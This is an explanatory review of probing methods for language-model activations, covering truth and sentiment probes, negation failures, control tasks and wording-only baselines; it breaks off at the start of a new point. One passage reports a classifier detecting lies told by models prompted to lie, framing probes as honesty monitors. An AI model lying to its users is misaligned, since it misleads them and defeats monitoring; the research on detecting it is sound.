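Scoring the truth and sentiment probes from a study like this on each other's data would give results that are hard to interpret, because each dataset leaves out the other concept.

Statements such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru" barely vary in sentiment, so training a truth probe on them does not penalize it for giving weight to sentiment. That weight would have little effect on the probe's scores for city statements but could have a large effect on its scores for reviews. If a sentiment probe were tested on the same city statements, its scores would be bunched together. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the result could depend on trivial differences, such as which country names have happier associations.

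Film reviews mostly have no truth value, but a truth probe will still score an opinion such as "The jokes fall flat", and the score may look confident. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with a difference-of-means probe that was supposed to abstain when a score fell outside the usual range for true or false statements. The probe confidently classified most statements that were neither true nor false as one or the other. So if a truth probe ranks positive reviews above negative ones, it may be responding to approval, to agreement or to words like "fails", and the reviews have no truth labels to help distinguish these.

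Truth and sentiment tend to be correlated in ordinary text. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) found that language models responded to false news headlines with more fear and anger than to true ones, possibly because false headlines are often sensational or alarming. A truth probe trained on headlines could therefore learn to use negative sentiment as a sign of falsehood.

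### A crossed set of sentences

A better test uses sentences that are clearly true or false *and* clearly pleasant or unpleasant. One way to write them is in blocks of four, each combining two subjects with two endings:

| | Spaceflight | Illness | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True, pleasant** | The crew of Apollo 13 survived their mission. | The common cold usually ends in recovery. | Humpback whales have become more common since 1970. |
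| **True, unpleasant** | The crew of Soyuz 11 died on their mission. | Untreated rabies usually ends in death. | Vaquitas have become rarer since 1970. |
| **False, pleasant** | The crew of Soyuz 11 survived their mission. | Untreated rabies usually ends in recovery. | Vaquitas have become more common since 1970. |
| **False, unpleasant** | The crew of Apollo 13 died on their mission. | The common cold usually ends in death. | Humpback whales have become rarer since 1970. |

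Within a block, each subject and each ending appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so no single word predicts truth. The endings unavoidably predict pleasantness, but a probe can't benefit from memorising them if the test blocks use different endings. None of the sentences contains "not", because truth probes can behave differently on negated statements.

With 200 blocks there would be 800 sentences, 200 in each cell. A random 140 blocks go to training and 60 to testing. Blocks must stay whole, since a probe that had trained on three of the Apollo and Soyuz sentences could work out the fourth. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

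1. Record the activation at the final full stop of every sentence, with no question or instruction, at every layer.
2. At each layer, train a truth probe and a sentiment probe on the same 560 training sentences, once by difference of means and once by regression.
3. Check each probe on its own concept in the test blocks.
4. Score the truth probe on pleasant versus unpleasant sentences, first among the true ones and then among the false ones, and average the two AUROCs.
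5. Score the sentiment probe on true versus false sentences, first among the pleasant ones and then among the unpleasant ones, and average again.

Each average would fall between about 0.43 and 0.57 by chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many test blocks.

Some additions would make the test more informative. Neutral sentences, such as "Apollo 13 launched in 1970" and "Soyuz 11 launched in 1970", would show whether the truth probe responds to emotional charge, whether pleasant or unpleasant. People could rate how pleasant each sentence is, as Cho and colleagues did for their moral statements, to check that the true and false sentences are equally pleasant. Scoring the sentiment probe on real reviews would show whether it responds to pleasant events and approving words in the same way. The test could also include the "transfer floor" described in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026),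 which is the score of a classifier that sees only the wording and goes through the same training and transfer as the probe.

Crossed training makes it important to use both types of probe, because regression now tilts the truth probe away from sentiment. In the earlier example of real overlap, where the cosine was 0.3 and the separations were 2 and 4, the truth probe scored 0.80 on sentiment. A discriminant probe trained on crossed sentences would score only 0.57 on sentiment, and its AUROC on truth would still be 0.92. If the noise is the same in every direction, the difference-of-means probe would stay at 0.80. A low score from regression therefore means that a probe can detect truth without detecting sentiment, even if the model's truth and sentiment directions overlap. With a cosine of 0.9, regression could not avoid the overlap, and the probe would still score 0.86 on sentiment.

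### What each result would mean

| Result in the test blocks | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| A probe is near 0.5 on its own concept | The probe has failed, and its transfer score is uninformative. |
| Both transfer scores are near 0.5 for both types of probe | The truth and sentiment directions are close to perpendicular at this layer, though other directions may overlap. |
| Difference of means is above 0.5 and regression is near 0.5 | The two directions overlap, but a probe can avoid the overlap. A truth monitor should train on crossed sentences. |
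| Both types of probe are well above 0.5 | The overlap is large, and even a probe trained to ignore sentiment can't fully escape it. |
| Both transfer scores are below 0.5 | The overlap is reversed, so unpleasant sentences get higher truth scores. |
| The truth probe transfers much better than the sentiment probe | Sentiment is probably easier to read than truth. Dividing each separation by the test concept's own would show whether the overlap is the same. |
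| The truth probe scores 0.7 among true sentences and 0.3 among false ones | The probe is responding to the subjects. Those with happy facts, like Apollo 13, appear in the true, pleasant cell and the false, unpleasant one. |
| A truth probe trained on other data transfers, but one trained on crossed sentences by the same method does not | The original training data probably caused the transfer. |
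| The wording-only classifier transfers as well as the probe | The words alone could explain the score. |

The two difference-of-means scores can be checked against each other. When either probe is applied to the other concept, the gap between the two classes' mean outputs equals the dot product of the truth and sentiment directions. Both scores should therefore fall on the same side of 0.5, apart from sampling error and differences in the shape of the activation distributions.

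If the directions overlap, the next step is to test whether the overlap affects the model's answers. One could take "The crew of Apollo 13 survived their mission", replace the part of its activation along the sentiment direction with the value from an unpleasant sentence, as Tigges and colleagues did with reviews, and ask the model whether the statement is true. The difference of means would be a sensible direction to try first. Sadeghi and Becker found that, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. They also compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. This test would need the same precaution, because a strong enough push in almost any direction could make a model give wrong answers.

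## Truth probes tested on new topics and on negated statements

A truth probe can be almost perfectly accurate on sentences such as "Lyon is in France" but rank true sentences below false ones when the sentences contain "not". This is the best-studied case of a truth probe learning a second concept from its training data. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether the probes or the language models cause the failure.

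### Statements with known answers

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that a large model would almost certainly know which were true. They built a series of datasets, most of them with a single topic and a fixed template:

| Dataset | Sample sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | True |
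| Spanish vocabulary | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False |
| Negated vocabulary | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False |
| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | True |

They tried to keep probes from succeeding through shortcuts in the wording. In the city sentences, they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so a sentence ending in "China" isn't especially likely to be true. They also joined pairs of city statements with "and", making each half independently true with a probability of 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that the whole sentence is true half the time.

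They also borrowed messier collections from other researchers. One consists of claims that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which counts as true.

### Transfers that worked and transfers that reversed

The results depended heavily on model size. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of three Llama 2 models along the two axes on which the activations varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. Both kinds separated in the same direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model.

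We would expect this pattern in the middle-sized model if it mainly represented whether the first number is larger than the second. That feature matches truth in every "larger than" sentence but is the opposite of truth in every "smaller than" sentence. A probe trained only on "larger than" sentences could learn it, score perfectly on held-out sentences of the same type, and then label true "smaller than" sentences as false and false ones as true.

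City sentences and their negations behaved in much the same way, except that the pattern changed from layer to layer within the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements in one set was opposite to the direction in the other. The two directions were perpendicular further on and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, which makes an affirmative sentence true and its negation false.

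If that is right, a probe should transfer better when it is trained on both statements and their opposites, because the unwanted feature then helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half. The results fit this prediction. Adding negated city sentences to the training set raised average accuracy on the other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. That improvement could come from having seen the word "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also raised accuracy, and this can't be explained by learning to handle a particular word, because no other dataset compares numbers.

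### Truth or probable text

A language model predicts text, so it must represent how probable a continuation is. In ordinary affirmative sentences, true continuations tend to be more probable than false ones. Among the city sentences, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave the text. A probe trained on these sentences to detect truth might therefore detect probability instead.

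Among negated statements, the more probable ones tend to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability to France, which would make the sentence false. The correlation between probability and truth drops to −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated vocabulary. A probe that tracks probability rather than truth should therefore do well on affirmative sentences and worse than chance on negated ones.

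To see how such a probe behaves, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", made up of 10,000 passages with no factual claim to judge. They had a Llama model write up to 100 tokens of text and then end with either its most likely next token or its 100th most likely. One passage is a market-research blurb about knitwear and another is a programming question. As described earlier, probes trained to tell likely endings from unlikely ones followed these correlations. Since the probes trained on both cities and negated cities did well on negated vocabulary, they must have relied on something besides probability.

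The steering experiments are less reassuring, because the direction from the "likely" data classifies truth poorly but changed the models' answers nearly as much as the direction from cities and negated cities. When Marks and Tegmark added the "likely" difference-of-means direction to the activations of false statements, the answers moved 70% of the way towards "true" in the 13-billion-parameter model and 68% in the largest. The direction from cities and negated cities moved them 85% and 81% of the way.

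Marks and Tegmark found this puzzling, but the choice of test sentences may explain part of it. They steered only on affirmative sentences about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated, so making a sentence seem more probable could easily look like making it seem true. Negated sentences would be a better test, because pushing towards "probable" should make the model more likely to answer "false", while pushing towards "true" should still make it answer "true".

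### The objection from negation

Marks and Tegmark were partly responding to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), in which Levinstein and Herrmann argued that existing probes didn't find truth at all. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had proposed earlier that year, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and trained it on late-layer activations from Llama 30B. The training data covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, nearly all in affirmative sentences.

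When they held out the scientific facts and tested the probes on those, accuracy was 81–83%, depending on the layer. They then inserted negations, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 37–41%. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would have done even worse on the negated facts. It would have given each negated fact the same label as the original, and since those labels were right about 82% of the time, it would have been right on only about 18% of the negations. Negation evidently affected these probes' outputs, but not enough to reverse them reliably.

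For the test on negated facts, Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of those facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly. In the equivalent test on negated statements about companies, accuracy was 57% to 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different sentences.

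They argue more generally that many properties coincide with truth in a dataset like this. A probe could be detecting that a sentence is true and contains no negation, that it is true and easy to verify online, or that most people believe it. Detecting any of these properties would produce high accuracy on the original test sets.

### A general truth direction and one that flips

In the most influential reply, *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that true and false statements separate within a plane of the activation space in models from both the Llama and Gemma families. One direction in this plane is a general truth direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they are negated. The other direction depends on polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. True statements score higher than false ones along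 it when the statements are affirmative, and lower when they are negated.

In simplified form, the activation of a statement is

activation = base + t × G + t × p × P

where G is the general direction and P the polarity-sensitive one. The number t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Four sentences show what the product t × p stands for:

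| Sentence | Truth (t) | Polarity (p) | t × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon is in Peru. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Lyon is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lyon is not in Peru. | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column, the product of truth and polarity, is 1 when the sentence mentions Lyon with France and −1 when it mentions Lyon with Peru. It therefore represents the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark had suspected, although it also tends to correlate with how probable the sentence is as text.

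In the two affirmative sentences, t and t × p are identical. If a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, the labels for these two concepts therefore have a correlation of 1. Switching from difference of means to regression can't solve this, because the two labels never differ in the training examples. Either method will use both directions, in proportion to how much each helps.

Under this formula, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(G + P) for affirmative statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) recovers the two directions from data by adding the affirmative and negated truth directions to get the general one and subtracting them to get the polarity-sensitive one.

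Now suppose G and P are perpendicular, with lengths g and q, and the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. A probe trained on affirmative statements has weights proportional to G + P. When it scores negated statements, the gap between true and false ones is proportional to (G + P) · (G − P), which equals g² − q². The sign of this gap depends only on which direction is longer:

| Length of G | Length of P | Cosine between affirmative and negated truth directions | AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
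|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

These invented numbers reproduce the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. The probe scores 0.999 on affirmative statements in every row, but its score on negated statements ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the usual check on held-out sentences doesn't reveal the failures on negated statements.

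Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes the problem, because the two contributions from P cancel and only G remains. Even in the top row, where P is twice as long, a probe trained this way would have an AUROC of 0.92 on both kinds of statement.

A few negated examples aren't enough, however. If a fraction f of the training data is negated, the difference of means is proportional to G + (1 − 2f)P. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so f was about 0.03, and the contribution from P to a difference-of-means probe would have shrunk by only about 7%. Their probes were nonlinear neural networks, which could in principle learn to treat negated sentences differently, but with so few examples it isn't surprising that they barely did.

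Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that learns the general truth direction and polarity separately. According to an Alignment Forum summary of their paper, *Truth is Universal*, the classifier labelled simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. It also correctly classified 95% of lies and honest answers in scenarios where the language model was prompted to lie, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

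In the comments on that summary, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of narrower features that agree on the statements tested so far. If so, it could fail in a new setting, such as French text, as the affirmative direction did on negations. The reply was that this was possible. The direction had worked on new topics, new sentence types and different final punctuation, but nobody can test every change.

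### The model matters, and so does the layer

Two later studies suggest that the two-dimensional plane depends on the model and the layer tested. Bürger and colleagues had treated it as a universal feature of language models.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the wrong thing. Its researchers trained four types of probe, including a neural network like the one above, on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. In the stronger models, the type of probe made little difference. The choice of model made a large one:

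| Models | Topics with transfer to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a topic could pass with a score too low to be useful in a monitor. They also used activations from a single layer of each model, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group.

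That second choice could matter a lot. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, published in April 2026, repeated the test at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative city sentences were almost perfect on other affirmative ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated city sentences, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but transferred well in the middle layers.

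The strengths of the two directions account for this. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained nearly four times as much of the truth-related variation as the general one. Variation is proportional to the square of length, so P was roughly twice as long as G, as in the top row of the table of invented numbers. At layer 12 each direction explained about a third of the variation, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Because Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, the April paper interprets their plane as one stage of a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth.

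*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also took its activations from layer 12, in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. If the general and polarity-sensitive directions are about equally strong there, transfer to negated statements should be close to chance, with some topics above 0.5 and others below. That fits the result, where the model passed on four of six topics, though it might have passed on all six if probed a few layers later.

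The choice of layer can't fully explain the failures, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even at layers 52, 56 and 60 of the 60-layer Llama 30B, well past the point where negation stops causing problems in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 30B was an older and weaker model, so their result fits better with the idea that capability matters. They also took the activation at the last word instead of the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes vary mainly with the word itself, although Levinstein and Herrmann found little difference between the two positions in their initial tests.

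### From sums to cities

The best evidence in the April paper that a probe can detect something close to truth comes from one trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". Half of the equations had wrong answers. At layer 25, this probe's AUROC averaged 0.96 across three kinds of sentences about cities: affirmative, negated and joined by "and". Because no AUROC can exceed 1, the score on negated sentences must have been at least 0.88.

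Neither association nor probability explains this well. The equations contain no cities, no countries and no "not". A probe that had learned to treat the probable answer as the right one should have ranked false negated city sentences above true ones.

Probes transferred better when the statements were easy to check. Transfer from equations to cities was weak when the equations had two operations instead of one. Among the factual tasks, probes had trouble with sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this counting task reached an AUROC of 0.82 on it, while a probe trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57, despite being nearly perfect on its own task. The two-city version doesn't require counting, since the model can check whether both cities match the country.

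The model may have no common signal for truth and instead use different signals for facts it can look up and facts it has to work out. Or it may often not have worked out the answer by the time it reaches the full stop, which would leave little truth signal to find. The score of 0.82 is evidence that the second explanation is incomplete, because something linked to the right answer was clearly present. But longer lists also make longer sentences, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects of length.

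The instructions around a statement can also change the truth direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple factual tasks became almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. With this prompt, probes trained on one-operation sums transferred perfectly to the city sentences. Changing the final colon to a full stop made no difference, but leaving out the word "Answer" largely restored the original direction. The direction seems to change because the model is about to answer, not merely because it has been asked a question. A probe trained in this setting may detect the model's upcoming "yes" or "no", a doubt that also arose over the value axis that Lu and colleagues found.

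### Invented cities and medicines

All the tests so far use statements that are either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model can't have learned anything about Staakess, so a probe that detects what the model has learned should classify the statement as neither true nor false.

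Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on cities, word definitions and the uses of medicines, with affirmative and negated sentences in each set. The medical statements, such as the true statement "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors", come from a drug database and are more technical than the usual test material. Three types of true-or-false probe, including the difference of means and the classifier from *Truth is Universal*, were modified so that they could abstain. These probes did moderately well on new statements from the dataset they were trained on and worse on the other two. As noted earlier, they also often confidently classified the invented items as true or false.

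Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that such probes find "proxy directions", which partly reflect truth but also pick up features correlated with it. Their own method, which trains on all three kinds of statement and uses every token instead of just the last one, transferred better between datasets. The directions it found for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, which suggests that a single axis from false to true is too simple.

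The evidence for proxies is suggestive, but the comparison puts the older probes at a disadvantage. Their training data included no invented cities, and nothing in their training pushed them to place such cities in the middle of the scale. An ordinary classifier trained on true, false and invented statements performed about as well as the new method when both used only the last token of sentences from their own dataset. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra category. The scores also combine all three categories, so a low score on a new dataset could reflect errors on invented items rather than errors in separating true statements from false ones.

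Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the model by pushing activations along each probe's direction, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The scores were 0.155 for the difference of means, 0.411 for the classifier from *Truth is Universal* and 0.439 for their own method. The *Truth is Universal* direction, which allows for negation, therefore influenced the model almost as much as the best one, even though it transferred poorly as a classifier.

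Probes trained on plain statements can also help identify correct answers to questions, but they aren't a reliable filter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* had Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions many times, and 55% of its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so the probe rejected few correct answers, but it accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

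### What negation cannot separate from truth

A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements isn't just detecting association or probability, because their correlation with truth reverses when "not" is added. For capable models probed at the right layer, this answers the most damaging part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, but not the rest. If people widely believe that Lyon is in France, they also widely believe that it is not in Peru, so a probe that detects common belief would pass the negation test too. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish being true from being commonly believed or verifiable.

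There is some reason to expect a model to learn such a feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. Distinguishing the two kinds of text improves the model's predictions of what comes next, and a linear truth direction emerges as a result. But real training text was written by people, and a text that repeats a popular mistake may be accurate about everything else. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that truth probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what people accept.

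Testing whether a probe detects truth or belief requires statements on which the two disagree, but the labels on such statements can themselves reflect belief. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the scientific facts in their data included the claim that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly true. On an example like that, a probe that detects what textbooks say could match the label better than one that detects truth. Researchers can correct such labels by consulting experts, and could then use popular misconceptions to separate truth from common belief. This method can't separate truth from expert opinion, because the labels come from experts.

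## Control tasks and wording-only baselines

Researchers use control tasks to check whether a probe has memorised its labels, and wording-only classifiers to check whether the text alone would give the same score. A probe can pass both checks and still respond to the wrong concept.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model. A probe trained on ELMo's activations can sort words into 45 parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. This accuracy doesn't show that ELMo represents parts of speech, because even if the activations only identify each word, the probe could learn word by word that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb.

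Their control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same throughout. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and recalling its label. A probe that has memorised the labels will also succeed on new sentences, as long as it met the words in training. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

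selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with small neural networks:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural networks could have done so almost entirely by memorising. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Shrinking the first network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, slightly lowered the selectivity of both networks.

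The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify rather than from representing grammar better.

### When two baselines disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control tasks can rank probing methods in the opposite order from another common baseline. Instead of training a separate classifier, they trained a prefix of 200 vectors that goes in front of the sentence and leads GPT-2 to output the part of speech itself. They compared this method with two ordinary probes on GPT-2, and on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters:

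| Method | Trained model, real task | Trained model, control task | Selectivity | Untrained model, real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the untrained model it barely beat the 12.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common part of speech, which suggests that it learns the least.

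Li and colleagues disputed an assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. The prefix's accuracy on the control task fell from 74.5% with the trained model to 7.7% with the untrained one, and the other two methods also did worse. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the model too, presumably because training makes words easier to tell apart.

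This is a good reason not to use selectivity to rank very different methods. It matters less when comparing linear probes at a single layer, and Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relied on control accuracy varying with the representation. Li and colleagues suggest that the untrained model's noise may prevent the prefix from learning anything. If so, the low score would be a poor measure of how much the prefix can memorise in a trained model.

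### Random labels by position

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) were more concerned about position as a shortcut than about memorised words. They had two models work through questions from 25 tasks step by step, then copied activations from the reasoning into a second run where the model had to answer at once. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise, and trained linear probes to predict these labels.

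Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far along the model was. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to measure this. One gives each position a random label, which a probe can predict only by detecting the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but nothing else predicts the label. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second.

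They also tested each task's probe on the other 24 tasks, where the average AUROC was 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The first control doesn't work here, because one task's random position labels have no relation to another's. The second control is still useful, because a probe that detects position will transfer between two tasks if early activations succeed more often in both. Its probes averaged only 0.518 and 0.507, so position explains little of the transfer.

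Shuffling the labels within each position breaks their link with everything except position, including question difficulty. If activations from easy questions recover the answer more often at every position, a probe could have high selectivity just by detecting easy questions.

### Why selectivity does not show concept specificity

Random labels can reveal memorising, but they can't reveal whether a probe relies on a real feature that tends to accompany the target property. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

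Suppose a model represents sentiment but not truth. Suppose also that 90% of the true sentences in a dataset are pleasant and 90% of the false ones are unpleasant. A probe trained on the truth labels could use sentiment alone and be right 90% of the time. If we gave each sentence a random label and retrained the probe, it would get 50% on new sentences. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, would be 40 points, the same as for a probe that detected truth with 90% accuracy.

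Kumar and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a model to discard a concept, the presence of negation words. A probe for negation still did better than chance, and its accuracy rose the more often the negation label matched the main-task label. They point out that the probe would keep this accuracy even if the model had discarded the concept completely, because the main-task features would still predict the negation label.

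*Probing the Probes* gives a more striking example from an image classifier. For each of 148 objects, the paper trains a normal probe and collects images that the probe wrongly classifies as containing the object. It then trains a second probe to tell these mistakes from other images without the object. The second probes were trained without any pictures of their objects, but they detected them with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the normal probes. With random labels, either kind of probe would score about 50% on new images, so both would look selective. Some of the resemblance comes from the method, since the first probe chose the second one's training images. Even so, the result shows how well a probe can do without any examples of its concept.

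Shuffling the labels separately for each example is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's because it leaves no pattern that could carry over to new examples, so even a probe that memorises every word would score about chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes with three possible labels had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91, which fell to an average of 0.332 after shuffling, almost exactly the one in three expected by chance.

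### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The wording-only classifier is often logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words or short strings of letters in a text and give more weight to rare ones. The classifier learns only from the probe's training examples.

*How High Is 0.6?*, an audit of published probes by Pranjal Garg from October 2026, builds a scale around the comparison between a probe and a simple classifier like this. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple features can reach, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom. A probe's result is then the share of the headroom it recovers:

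share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's experiments shows why the ceiling matters. He trained small models to combine the results of several studies, which required them to infer how much the studies really differed, and then probed the models for the studies' combined precision. When he switched to data with more measurement noise, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. It fell because the new data contained less information to recover, not because the representation was worse. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered 78% of the gap between them before the change and 82% after it.

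Whether a probe looks informative can depend on the baseline, so choosing one takes judgement. Garg also examined a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where a linear probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. A classifier that used only the square's position and the move number did worse, at 62%. But a classifier that was also given who had placed each disc, and ignored the flips that change a disc's colour, did better than the probe, at 80%.

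### Truth probes compared with wording

Garg applied this method to Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets and difference-of-means probes. He set the ceiling at 1, which can only understate the share recovered. A better text classifier might score higher on the same words, so the floors could be too low and the share overstated.

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the wording classifier had an accuracy near 0.5 for most datasets, including 0.46 for cities. But its accuracy was 0.99 for "larger than" sentences and 0.97 for "smaller than" ones. Word pairs such as "than seventy" show which number comes second, so the classifier can probably compare the numbers by adding up a weight for each. A probe's high accuracy within either of these two datasets is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

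Transfer between datasets is more informative:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

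In the first row, the probes recover (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the headroom. Number comparisons and statements about Spanish words have few words in common, so the probes must have relied on something the model computes, though not necessarily truth. Marks and Tegmark's probe for probable text was also accurate on Spanish vocabulary and would have scored above this floor.

In the last row, the wording classifier gets every sentence wrong. It has learned that a large first number means "true", which is backwards for "smaller than" sentences. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model is wrong 93% of the time, which fits the earlier evidence that this model mainly represents which number is larger.

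The 70-billion-parameter model's score of 0.55 shows hardly any transfer compared with guessing. With a floor of 0, the formula would misleadingly give its probe 55% of the headroom. A classifier that is always wrong is using a perfect cue in reverse, so its score of 0 doesn't mean that the wording contains no information. Garg therefore doesn't use the formula when the floor is well below chance.

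The floor of 0.35 for negated cities has a similar cause. That dataset repeats every pair of city and country with the opposite label, so a classifier that memorised the pairs gets them wrong. The larger model's probe scored about the same, 0.37, but it may not have memorised pairs, since a probe that detects the association between a city and its country would also score below 0.5.

### Where wording does nearly as well

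The audit's result for user attributes was much less favourable. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's wording classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98, within 0.02 of the probe's accuracy for every attribute.

Language models had written the conversations while playing users with particular attributes, so the text contained many clues to those attributes. Some of the clues came from the style of the model that wrote the text, since accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama. The chat model may well represent its user's age, but we can't tell from these conversations.

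Other recent work has found that wording goes a long way:

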